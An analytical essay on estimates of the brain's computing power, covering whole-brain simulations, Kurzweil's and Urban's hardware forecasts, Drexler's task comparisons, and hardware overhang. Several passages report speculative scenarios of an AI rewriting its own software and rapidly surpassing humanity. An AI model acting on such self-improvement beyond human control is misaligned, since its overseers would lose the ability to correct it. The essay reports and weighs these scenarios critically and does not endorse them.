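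The planned network has nearly as many neurons as the human cortex, but perhaps not nearly as many connections. Golosio and colleagues also calculate that Leonardo could hold 3.5 × 10^13 connections, which they call about 10 percent of the human cortex. By that estimate, the planned network's 100 trillion connections would be less than a third of the cortex's. Diesmann's hopes for the project rest on its size. *We're about to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer* quotes him as saying that large networks can do "qualitatively different things" from small ones. That may be true, but a count of neurons and synapses cannot show what those things are, or whether a randomly connected network would do them.

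LineShine's network has more biological structure. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to decide how many neurons to place in each small block of tissue and how likely the blocks were to be connected. They compared simulated activity under normal and epileptic conditions and found irregular, clustered firing in the epileptic version. They claim such models are now practical for studying brain disorders and testing treatments. But they do not report how much slower than real time the simulation ran, so a calculation like the one for K is impossible for LineShine.

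### How far off is a simulated brain?

In 2013 Diesmann argued that if K could represent 1 percent of the brain's network, an exascale computer (10^18 FLOP/s) would be able to simulate all of it, down to individual neurons and synapses. He hoped for such machines within a decade. The LineShine simulation supports his prediction in terms of size alone. It had 50 times as many neurons as K's network and about ten times as many synapses, and ran on nodes with about 200 times K's peak speed. An earlier project, the Digital Brain, also reached 86 billion neurons in 2024, with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 chips, although Golosio and colleagues note that it did not store individual synapses.

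Henry Markram, who led the European Union's billion-euro Human Brain Project at its launch, had been more ambitious. In Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, he wrote that the first simulations of the human brain could be running by the end of the 2010s and would help researchers test theories of the brain and develop new therapies. National Geographic's *Will we ever simulate the brain?* reported that many neuroscientists objected strongly, usually arguing that the brain was too complicated and poorly understood.

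The critics' objection still applies to the newest simulations. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought there was too little evidence to set its rules across the whole brain. They also acknowledge that the output of simulations like theirs appears not to match the signals in brain scans. The mouse simulation also lacks learning, detailed sensory input and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions. Arkhipov warned that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He said simulations even at the scale of a monkey's brain were now technically feasible, but making them realistic would take far more experimental data.

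Getting those data may be harder than getting the computers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain, with five compartments for each neuron, would take a cluster close in capability to Colossus, a data centre that xAI has already built. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick. According to the review, the largest piece of human cortex mapped in full detail is about a cubic millimetre. The usual mapping method requires preserved tissue, so it cannot follow connections as they change in a living person. Zhang is concerned with copying a particular individual, which is harder than simulating a typical brain, but nobody has a complete wiring map of a typical human brain either.

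Scientists do have a wiring map for the fruit fly. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* (2026) reports a map of an adult male's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, one for every 500,000 in a human brain. Within days, programmers had connected networks based on it to video games. In one early clip, the character Mario kept taking off and bumping into a wall. These were hobby projects, so they are weak evidence of what a fly simulation could do, but they show that having a wiring map doesn't automatically reproduce the animal's abilities.

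So K's simulation of 1 percent of a brain was a poor guide to how soon a working simulated brain would arrive. Faster computers alone increased the neuron count fiftyfold, but they cannot provide the missing measurements.

### Whether AI needs to copy neurons

Human-level AI is not necessarily as far off as a full brain simulation. Simulating a brain means reproducing the activity of its parts, while matching one means getting the same results by any method, and the two can require very different amounts of computation. At K's pace, simulating a whole brain for the minute it takes someone to do a long division would take more than five months, even if K had enough memory. A pocket calculator gives the answer immediately, without modeling any of the neurons a person uses. Moravec's estimate for the whole brain allowed 1,000 instructions per neuron each second, while K had about 14 million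 times as many operations available per neuron for each second it simulated.

Neuroscientists often look for descriptions of the brain that take less computing power to simulate. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of models that track the average activity of groups of neurons, argues that detailed simulations still take too much computing power to run repeatedly with different settings or to fit to individual patients, and that simpler models will probably remain necessary even as detailed ones improve. These simpler models are meant to explain biology, not to match human abilities, but they rest on a similar hope that much of the detail can be left out.

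But long division is an easy case, because people are bad at arithmetic and programmers know exactly how to do it. The slowness of K's simulation does not show that equally good shortcuts exist for seeing, moving or reasoning. If some of these abilities depended on biological details that no simpler program could replace, the computing power needed to simulate a brain would matter a great deal to AI.

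A complete simulation that behaved like a person would set an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain, since a machine that powerful could do so by copying it. The existing simulations cannot set that limit. Learning and the other missing processes would require more computing power, while better software and chips designed for spikes could reduce the requirement, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. K's result also doesn't count against Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, because that is an estimate for performing the brain's tasks, and K's random network performed none of them.

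## The thousand-dollar computer at one-thousandth of a brain

Only governments and large companies can afford a machine like K, so its speed is a poor guide to the computing power most AI researchers have. Ray Kurzweil preferred to count the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. In "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited," an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the brain at 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2023.

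In *The artificial intelligence revolution* (2015), published on his website Wait But Why, the blogger Tim Urban wrote that a $1,000 computer had about a trillionth of human capacity in 1985, a billionth in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015. The fraction had grown a thousandfold each decade, so although Urban granted that a thousandth "doesn't sound like much", at the same rate it would reach parity in 2025. He thought that a machine with human-level intelligence might then improve itself until every living thing was at its mercy. ChatGPT Lab's *AI革命* reprints the essay beside a Japanese translation.

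These fractions apply only to hardware. Urban said that raw computing power does not make a computer generally intelligent, though his phrase "human level" makes that easy to forget.

Kurzweil reached his brain estimate much as Moravec did. He took a published figure for one part of the brain and scaled it up by weight to the whole brain, then did the same with other parts. Urban thought the method sounded "a little iffy" but was reassured that the totals always came out near 10^16. That agreement shows that the published figures are consistent, but they could all be wrong in the same direction. Kurzweil meant 10^16 to cover only what each region of the brain does. He thought a computer would need about 10^19 to simulate the important details of every neuron and connection.

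### Counting the doublings

A fraction of a brain becomes a date once someone supplies a doubling time:

years to parity = doubling time × log2(1/fraction)

The logarithm to base 2 is the number of times the fraction must double to reach one. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, which is close enough to a thousand for these estimates.

| Fraction of a brain | Doublings needed | Doubling every year | Every two years | Every three years |
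|---|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 19.9 | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years |
| One thousandth | 10.0 | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| One percent | 6.6 | 7 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| One half | 1 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

Large errors in the brain estimate therefore cause fairly small errors in the date. If the brain needs 10^19 calculations per second instead of 10^16, Urban's computer of 2015 had a millionth of the brain's capacity, not a thousandth. That adds ten doublings, which take only a decade if computing power doubles every year, but thirty years if it doubles every three. The doubling time therefore matters as much as the brain estimate.

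Kurzweil believed the doubling time was itself shrinking. By his count, it had fallen from three years early in the twentieth century to two years in the middle and one year by 2005. His explanation was a feedback loop. He assumed that computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Those two assumptions give ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil then added that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes each doubling come sooner than the last. He fitted a curve of this kind to machines of the twentieth century:

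calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve reaches 10^16 calculations per second in 2023 and 10^19 around 2031, so on this view a brain estimate a thousand times larger delays the date by less than nine years. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, as much as ten billion human brains.

Urban's dates don't match the version of Moore's law he cited. He described computing power as doubling every two years, but his dates imply a thousandfold gain per decade, which means doubling every year. If computers had doubled every two years and reached a thousandth of a brain in 2015, they would have been at about one thirty-three-millionth in 1985, rather than Urban's trillionth, and would reach parity in 2035. Even Kurzweil's curve has only about 25 doublings between 1985 and 2015, while Urban's fractions require 30.

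### Filling Lake Michigan

Kurzweil blamed disbelief in his forecasts on the "intuitive linear view", a phrase of his that Fortune quotes. In a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he argued that even people who have lived through accelerating change tend to expect the latest rate to continue. Urban added that a small piece of a steep curve looks almost straight, so a few years of experience can't correct the mistake.

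Kurzweil's favourite illustration of repeated doubling was a chessboard with one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The thirty-third square holds more rice than the first 32 combined. The journalist Kevin Drum used Lake Michigan to illustrate the same kind of growth in a 2013 article for Mother Jones.

Drum asked readers to imagine the lake empty in 1940, around when the first programmable computers appeared. *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology* quotes his rule for filling it: add one fluid ounce, then two ounces eighteen months later, then four, and keep doubling. He chose this lake because its volume in fluid ounces roughly equals the number of calculations per second he attributed to the brain. ConservativeHome recounts that the water is barely detectable after fifty years and only a few inches deep in places by 2010, but the lake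 is full by 2025.

In 2010 the lake is ten doublings from full, so it holds about a thousandth of its capacity. Someone who had watched it for seventy years and assumed it was filling at a constant rate would expect to wait another 70,000 years. Because the water doubles every eighteen months, the lake is full in fifteen years, and half the water arrives in the last eighteen months.

Drum also used the four fractions that Urban later made famous. The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) quotes him as saying that computers had gone from a trillionth of a brain's power to a billionth, a millionth and now a thousandth, which was still "a bit of a joke" and not much better than a hamster. He thought this explained why decades of growth had not felt like progress towards AI. Both writers expected computers to match the brain in 2025, but they implied different rates of progress. At one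 doubling every eighteen months, each thousandfold step takes fifteen years, so Drum's lake would have been a trillionth full in about 1965, twenty years before Urban's computer reached that fraction.

### A short step from chimpanzee to human

The same arithmetic suggests that the final approach to human capacity could look sudden. A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly a thousandth of the human number, and a chimpanzee's has about a third of the human number. If a brain's computing power is proportional to its number of neurons, a computer needs about ten doublings to go from mouse to human capacity, and more than eight of them are needed to reach the chimpanzee. With yearly doublings, going from chimpanzee to human takes about nineteen months.

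Urban pictured intelligence as a staircase on which humans stand just above chimpanzees. Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) quotes a passage in which Urban imagined a machine two steps above humans and thought it would be as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees. He also drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that the least and most intelligent people are very close together on any scale that includes animals. Observers might therefore watch an AI improve through the level of various animals, smile when it reached that of a "village idiot", and soon find that it had passed Einstein.

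Neuron counts are weak support for this. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, yet elephants don't build skyscrapers. Much of the human advantage also comes from language, writing and large communities, as Urban says elsewhere in the essay. People took thousands of years to develop these after their brains had reached roughly their present size. A machine could skip much of that time by learning from what people have already written, so a sudden last step is still possible, but the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show how likely it is.

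The staircase also has no units. In Urban's most dramatic scenario, an AI goes from the understanding of a four-year-old to superintelligence in about two and a half hours. That is far too little time for hardware to double even once, so the scenario depends on the AI rewriting its own software. *Why might we expect a fast takeoff?* connects hardware and software by arguing that a program as clever as Einstein would think faster each time someone moved it to a faster computer, and could use the extra speed to work on AI instead of physics.

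### What $1,000 has bought

Kurzweil's data show that he was too optimistic about 2023. In the Bessemer Venture Partners interview *AI escape velocity* and his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he presents a graph of the computing power that one inflation-adjusted dollar could buy between 1939 and 2023. It begins at 0.000007 calculations per second and ends with a Google machine at 130 billion. At that rate, $1,000 buys 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second, or 1.3 percent of his brain estimate. His 2005 curve was too high by a factor of nearly 80, or a little over six doublings.

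The graph covers 54 doublings in 84 years, an average of one every 19 months, but the doublings have not sped up as Kurzweil expected. Urban put the figure for 2015 at about 10^13 calculations per second for $1,000. That figure doubled fewer than four times in the eight years to the Google machine, or about once every 26 months. On Kurzweil's curve, the doubling time would have fallen to 11 months by 2023.

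The next table starts from the Google machine and extends both observed rates. Its last row uses an estimate by Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher.

| Brain estimate (calculations per second) | Share that $1,000 bought in 2023 | Parity if power doubles every 19 months | Parity if it doubles every 26 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 130 percent | Already reached | Already reached |
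| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 13 percent | 2028 | 2029 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil, regions) | 1.3 percent | 2033 | 2037 |
| 10^19 (Kurzweil, neurons) | 0.0013 percent | 2048 | 2058 |
| 10^21 (Dettmers) | 0.000013 percent | 2059 | 2072 |

A single new machine can shift these dates by years. In a later talk, transcribed on a page titled *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says an Nvidia chip has raised the total gain since 1939 from the earlier graph's 20 quadrillionfold to 75 quadrillionfold. If both totals start from the same machine, $1,000 now buys about 5 × 10^14 calculations per second, or 5 percent of his brain estimate. The talk dates from 2025 at the latest, so the doubling time since 2015 would be 21 months or less. A $1,000 computer would still be about 20 times too slow to meet Urban's date of 2025.

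The price trend also depends heavily on which machines one compares, and choosing a different machine for each date could produce almost any result. Urban's essay mentions the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, which cost $390 million and could do 34 quadrillion calculations per second. That was more than three times Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain, and Urban concluded that the raw power for human-level AI existed in 2015. But Tianhe-2 provided only about 9 × 10^10 calculations per second for each $1,000, less than a hundredth of what he said $1,000 could buy. Part of the difference is that a supercomputer's price includes much more than its chips. In 2020, the V100 gave buyers about 10^13 FLOP/s for $1,000, the same as Urban's figure for 2015. The V100 was an expensive data-centre chip, so this match does not show that prices stood still for five years.

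Supercomputers have followed the slower version of Moore's law. LineShine is about 65 times as fast as Tianhe-2, which is six doublings in the eleven years after Urban's essay.

Measuring how fast computers move data gives a different estimate. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* used a benchmark that counts how many links in a network a computer can follow each second. It put the brain between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 links per second, and the best supercomputer on the benchmark at 0.23 × 10^14. By this measure, the best machine in 2015 was somewhere between a thirtieth of a brain and rough equality with one, whereas Urban had a supercomputer beating the brain threefold that year. Renting a brain's worth of communication would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. If prices fell tenfold every four years, a rate AI Impacts called a "fairly wild guess", the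 cost would reach $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years.

Drum later revised his forecast. In Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018), he expected affordable computers with human power in "another decade or so", or about 2028. He meant affordable to almost any AI researcher, not to home users. Kotak kept to the original date. In *Prashant Kotak's Shortform*, he wrote after the end of 2025 that Lake Michigan had filled up and that machine intelligence would be well beyond humanity's before 2030. The imaginary lake was bound to fill on schedule, because Drum's rule sets how much water to add. Whether computers kept up depends on their prices, and by Kurzweil's figures they had not.

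### Whether the doublings can continue

No exponential trend in the physical world can go on forever. Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies slow down. In his account, which Urban repeats, each one follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off as it matures. Engineers cannot keep shrinking transistors indefinitely, so Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip, has to end.

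Kurzweil replies that another technology takes over. He was confident that computing would keep accelerating after the "well-anticipated demise" of Moore's law, and that engineers would eventually build at the scale of molecules. His main evidence is his long graph, which covers several kinds of hardware. He points out that a viewer can't see where one ends and the next begins. He also found that recessions, including the Great Depression, affected economic growth only temporarily.

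This record is a good reason to expect some further growth, but it doesn't guarantee that the next technology will arrive on time. A forecast can also fail while growth continues. Kurzweil missed his 2023 forecast because growth since 2005 was slower than he expected, even though the trend never broke. He accepts that matter and energy are apparently finite, so he and his critics agree that limits exist but disagree about when they will matter.

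How much this objection matters depends on how many doublings remain. Reaching 10^16 takes about six more from the Google machine of 2023, fewer than the industry's average pace would produce in twenty years. Reaching 10^21 takes almost 23, and much more could go wrong before then.

The estimate of 10^21 comes from an essay by Dettmers (2015), who argued that Kurzweil had badly underestimated the brain. Dettmers held that a neuron also does much processing in its dendrites, which makes it closer to a small network of artificial units than to the single input-adding unit that most comparisons assume. His figure is 100,000 times Kurzweil's 10^16, which adds between 16 and 17 doublings, or a delay of 17 years if each doubling takes one year and 50 years if each takes three.

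In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith puts the chance that matching the brain's performance takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10 percent, which would make Dettmers's figure close to the top of the plausible range. The dispute is partly about whether a computer has to reproduce the processing in dendrites or only its useful results. If Dettmers is right, the alarm based on growth was premature by decades, though steady doubling would still reach his figure within the lifetimes of many people alive today.

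### Hardware without software

A computer as powerful as a brain can't do anything humanlike until someone writes or trains the right program, as Kurzweil and Moravec both accept. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil says most observers expected hardware to match the brain within about twenty years, but that it was "more controversial" whether the software would exist. Carlsmith warns that the software "may be very hard to create". Urban wrote that no one really knew how to make a computer smart.

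Kurzweil expected researchers to get the software largely by studying how the brain works. Urban listed that approach and two others. Programmers could imitate evolution by letting programs compete at a task and combining the winners' code, or they could build a computer that does AI research and improves itself. He called all three strategies far-fetched but was sure that one would work eventually. The evolution of the human brain shows that human intelligence is physically possible, but not how long people will take to reproduce it.

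A better reply is Moravec's explanation for AI's slow early progress, that software has to wait for hardware. Dettmers, though a critic, says deep learning supports Kurzweil on this point, because researchers had good ideas in the 1990s that only became practical once they could use graphics chips. Drum called software the "gating item" and expected research to take off when tens of thousands of people, instead of one or two hundred with enormous budgets, had computers as powerful as a human brain.

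On this view, a period of software development begins once hardware matches the brain. The doubling formula can't be used to predict how long that period will last, so Kurzweil and Drum both had to guess. Dettmers reports that Kurzweil allowed ten years, from brain-level hardware in 2020 to human-level AI in 2030. In 2018 Drum expected the hardware in about ten years and true AI in twenty or thirty, a gap of ten to twenty years.

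Software can also perform difficult tasks before computers match the brain's capacity. In January 2015 Urban called it "spectacularly difficult" to build a computer that could tell a dog from a cat. The image-recognition network ResNet-152, which took 10^19 FLOP to train, appeared later that year. If one calculation counts as one FLOP, Urban's $1,000 computer, with a thousandth of the brain's capacity, could in principle have trained it in about twelve days and then classified a thousand pictures a second. His $1,000 computer of 1995, with a billionth of the brain's capacity, would have needed more than 30,000 years just to train it. Kurzweil was right that researchers needed faster machines to build such programs, but a thousandth of the brain's capacity was enough for this task.

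## Drexler's comparison of single tasks, and hardware that waits for software

One way to estimate the whole brain's computing power is to take a program that does one of the brain's jobs and divide the computation it uses by the estimated fraction of the brain that does the same job. Moravec did this with the retina. In chapter 40 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler did it with AI systems that recognise pictures, transcribe speech and translate. He concluded that an Nvidia computer on sale for $150,000 in 2017 probably had more raw computing power than a human brain. Its speed was 960 teraFLOP/s, which he rounded up to one petaFLOP/s, or 10^15 FLOP/s.

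### From one task to the whole brain

For each task, Drexler compared the share of the machine's power that a program uses when it works at a human pace to the share of the brain's current activity that a person would need for the same work.

machine's capacity ÷ brain's capacity = share of the brain ÷ share of the machine

His most striking example is Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu that transcribes English and Mandarin about as accurately as people do:

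- Keeping up with one speaker takes about 10^9 FLOP/s, a millionth of the machine's power.
- The parts of the cortex that deal with sound and meaning probably make up more than 1 percent of the brain. Drexler supposed that the task would need a tenth of that, or a thousandth of the brain.
- A thousandth divided by a millionth is 1,000, so the machine has 1,000 times the brain's capacity.

The machine could transcribe a million speakers at once, while a human brain could transcribe a thousand if all its tissue were devoted to the task.

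Google's Inception, which sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second. Drexler supposed the same task would take 1 percent of the visual cortex, or a thousandth of the brain, which gives a ratio of 100. Google's translation program needs about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second. He thought a person might use 1 percent of the brain's activity on vocabulary, grammar and idiom to do this, which also gives a ratio of 100. Moravec's figures for the retina give about 10, or more than 100 if the retina is much busier than ordinary brain tissue.

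Drexler's conclusion was more cautious than most of his examples. He estimated that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s has about 10 times the brain's capacity or more, which makes the brain equivalent to 10^14 FLOP/s at most. By Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain, the same machine has a tenth of the brain's capacity.

An advantage of this method over counting synapses is that it doesn't require an estimate of how many arithmetical operations a spike is equivalent to, because it compares a program's computing needs with a computer's capacity, and the brain tissue used for a task with the whole brain. All the uncertainty is in one number, the share of the brain that the task uses.

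### How much of the brain a task uses

Nobody has measured that share for any of the three tasks. If the true share is a tenth of Drexler's guess, the brain estimate is ten times higher. The table shows how small the share would have to be for the brain to need 10^15 or 10^17 FLOP/s. It gives the share as a number of neurons, assuming all 86 billion contribute equally.

| Task | FLOP/s at human pace | Drexler's share of the brain | Brain estimate that follows | Neurons for the task if the brain needs 10^15 | Neurons if it needs 10^17 |
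|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pictures | 10^10 | 1/1,000 | 10^13 | 860,000 | 8,600 |
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 1/1,000 | 10^12 | 86,000 | 860 |
| Translating | 10^11 | 1/100 | 10^13 | 8.6 million | 86,000 |

If the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, then 860 neurons could do the work of Deep Speech 2, which is less than a thousandth of the roughly one million neurons in a honeybee's brain. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the number falls below one neuron. Drexler found such small shares of the brain implausible. For the early stages of vision, he thought it would be hard to defend any share above a tenth or below a thousandth, and his picture-sorting example uses a thousandth.

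Drexler's argument would be persuasive if the programs did what the neurons do, but they do much less. Inception labels a picture. A person looking at the same scene also sees where things are, how far away they are and how they are moving, and expectations from elsewhere in the brain affect even the first stages of seeing. Deep Speech 2 transcribes words without understanding the conversation. Drexler knew this, so he compared each program only with the share of the brain needed for its narrow task. But no patch of cortex does only that task, so the share is hard to measure by experiment. Suppose that listening takes a thousandth of the brain, and that transcription is 1 percent of what those neurons accomplish. The share then drops to one part in 100,000, and the ratio of the machine's capacity to the brain's falls from 1,000 to 10. For that ratio to fall to 1, transcription would have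 to be only a thousandth of what those neurons accomplish.

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith gives less weight to estimates of this kind, including one he based on the visual cortex, partly because it is unclear what that region is doing.

The choice of tasks also favours the machine. Drexler could use only tasks that programs already did well, because a task that no program could do in 2017, such as designing a good experiment, had no FLOP/s figure to put into the formula. The tasks he could use may be the ones that need the least computation. He also left out the brain activity that forms long-term memories. The three examples make it hard to believe that perception needs 10^20 FLOP/s, but they are weaker evidence about the most demanding things people do.

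### Enough hardware, and no software

One early reader singled out the chapter and wrote, "I find that scary." Another wondered whether Drexler meant the reverse, that a brain's work takes ten or more such machines. A third explained that Drexler did not mean this, and called his actual claim "rather terrifying".

Some writers fear that the missing software will arrive when computers are already powerful enough to run it fast. On a computer weaker than the brain, a program with human abilities would think slowly, and people would have years to adjust while faster machines were built. On a computer with ten times the brain's capacity, the program could do the work of ten people from its first day. Drexler expected hardware to have already passed human capacity when software with broad abilities emerged.

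Forecasters call this situation a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as one in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. If the software comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI costs a great deal to run. Writers also use the term in other senses. *Taboo “compute overhang”* criticizes this and proposes defining it as how much developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. Chess had an overhang in the AI Impacts sense, since cheap computers of the mid-1990s could have matched Kasparov with software that programmers wrote years later.

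An overhang could produce many copies of a program, because copying software costs almost nothing, or a single program that thinks very fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate how fast in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with the fastest neurons, which they take to fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a computer needed a thousand sequential switching steps to do the work of one spike, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

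That argument concerns the speed limit and has little bearing on the amount of hardware. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed needs as many operations per second as 10,000 minds at normal speed, or 10^19 FLOP/s if a brain needs 10^15. Their count of a thousand steps also covers only the effect of a spike. They leave out the work of calculating whether a neuron should fire, though they would be surprised if that took many more steps in sequence. AI Impacts describes a third possibility, in which developers give the program more hardware than a brain's worth and it becomes more intelligent than any person.

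Drexler expected broad ability to come from many specialised programs working together, with increasingly general ones appearing along the way, rather than from one program that changed everything overnight. His estimate supplies the hardware half of the overhang argument, but someone who fears a sudden jump needs a separate reason to think the software will arrive all at once.

### Why the argument needs low estimates

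The higher the estimate of the brain's computing power, the less likely it is that computers are already powerful enough and lack only the software. J. Storrs Hall accepted Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as a reasonable upper bound in Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, written when Moravec's updated article had just gone online. But he pointed out that people who worry about overhangs need to think about lower bounds. A high estimate is useful for a planner who wants to be sure of having enough computing power, but whether a dangerous program could already run depends on the smallest amount that might be enough.

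Hall divided Moravec's figure by ten, because the retina is highly optimised for its task while much of the brain is wiring, and settled on 10^13 to 10^14. That much computing power cost between $25,000 and $250,000 at the time, and he expected the price to fall to a few thousand dollars at most by 2020. He was right about the lower figure, since a $10,000 V100 supplied ten times that much computing power.

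He did not think the requirement could be much lower, because large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, and evolution would have shrunk them if a smaller brain did nearly as well. He also thought most of that capacity was used for learning, especially for forming new concepts, which squirrels do without. If he was right, Drexler's examples leave out the learning that needs most of the capacity.

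Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gave an even lower estimate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) asked what hardware would be needed, about three years after the method became widely known, to run an AI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave a 75 percent chance that one January 2023 gaming computer would be enough, assuming it had an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

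Byrnes began with Carlsmith's count of spikes arriving at synapses and kept the lower part of the range, 10^13 to 10^14 a second. He allowed one FLOP for each arrival, where Carlsmith allows up to 100, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s. He suspected the real requirement was perhaps a hundred times lower, because a program built on the brain's principles would not have to imitate its cells. He later illustrated this with a 1990 Nintendo games console, which ran at about 3 megahertz. Personal computers running at 25 megahertz in the 1990s could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a nearly perfect imitation needed a machine 120 times faster than those computers.

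The programmers who imitated the console knew what it had to do, but nobody knows the brain's principles well enough to say how much a program could leave out. Byrnes didn't justify his factor of a hundred. His biggest doubt was that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with far more computing power. The 108 people who had answered a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, several thousand times the speed of his graphics card.

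Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that developing advanced AI sooner could make the transition slower, because fewer chips would already exist to run it. Byrnes replied that it was too late to avoid an overhang this way. Gamers owned most of the roughly 130,000 RTX 4090s sold by then, and no government could easily supervise what ran on them.

### The memory bottleneck

Moving data, which slowed the simulation on K, could also slow a brain-like AI. A processor's memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can fetch data from memory. An RTX 4090 can fetch about 10^12 bytes a second, far too few to keep its arithmetic units busy unless they use each number many times.

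Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI hardware, raised this in an exchange with Byrnes. A synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it, so the brain has no such bottleneck. Cannell calculated that running a network with 10^14 synapses would mean moving about 10^14 bytes a second, which would require a hundred RTX 4090 graphics cards. He also said that graphics chips reach their advertised speed only when they multiply large, full tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, and filling the gaps with zeros would raise the work to about 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts's estimate based on communication, roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, is also far above Byrnes's figure.

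Byrnes thought the brain's useful knowledge would fit into 10 gigabytes, which the card could read in full a hundred times a second. Cannell replied that the most compact way to store knowledge is rarely the quickest way to use it, and that the brain uses extra synapses so that it has less work to do. In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That much would not fit into the card's own 24 gigabytes of memory, and the card could read it only ten times a second. Byrnes still kept his odds at 75 percent because he expected programmers to find ways around any shortage.

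Drexler's ratios have the same problem. His figure of 1,000 for speech holds only if a petaFLOP/s machine could in practice transcribe a million speakers at once. If bandwidth limited it to a tenth of its peak speed, the ratio would be 100.

Limited memory bandwidth is a good reason to doubt that one gaming computer is enough, but it doesn't remove the overhang, because a small company could buy a hundred graphics cards. Bandwidth also matters less when a chip runs many identical copies of a program instead of one, because the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it for all of them, at least until the copies learn different things.

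### The world's chips, counted in brains

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 10^15 FLOP/s for each H100 and for each brain, the sum is short:

20 million × 10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s per brain = 20 million brains

That is about one brain for every 400 people alive. Chips can run all 168 hours of the week, so they would match the weekly hours of about 84 million people working 40-hour weeks. The stock tripled in 2025, and at that pace it would grow tenfold in a little over two years.

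This total is the most human-equivalent programs that the chips could run at once, if such programs existed, each needed 10^15 FLOP/s and no chip ever waited for data. It depends most on the brain estimate. The stock equals 200 million brains at Drexler's limit of 10^14, but 200,000 at 10^17. Uncertainty about the chips is much smaller. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of about one and a half times in either direction. It also defines the H100-equivalent by 8-bit operations, while the total here uses 16-bit operations. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations, so the total would about double if the programs used them.

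Counting by bandwidth gives a much smaller number. An H100 can fetch a little over 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, so by Cannell's estimate, matching one brain would take about 30 of them, and the world's stock would equal roughly 700,000 brains. The conversion is rough because, as Epoch AI warns, chips with equal H100 ratings can differ in memory and bandwidth. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the rapid arrival of advanced AI, also uses bandwidth to calculate how many AI research agents a company could run.

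Not all of these chips are available. Installation takes months, so Epoch AI thinks that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total, by Epoch AI's count, and would have to agree to any large diversion of chips. The chips also need a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that an earlier total of 15 million H100-equivalents drew more than 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each, compared with 20 watts for the brain.

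### Training, and whether the hardware is really waiting

Drexler also calculated that a petaFLOP/s machine could train the picture and speech systems in hours and the translator in weeks, while people take months or years to learn the same skills. He admitted that such programs need enormous amounts of data and generalise poorly, and a system with all of a person's abilities could take far more training. In that case, the first owner of such a system would probably be one of the few organisations that can afford a huge training run, not someone with a gaming computer.

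But training that takes a lot of computation can make the overhang larger. On Drexler's figures, training the translator takes 10^21 FLOP, or about twelve days on his machine. The same machine could then run 10,000 copies at human pace. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) argued that the hardware used to train a human-level AI by current methods could run millions of copies of it.

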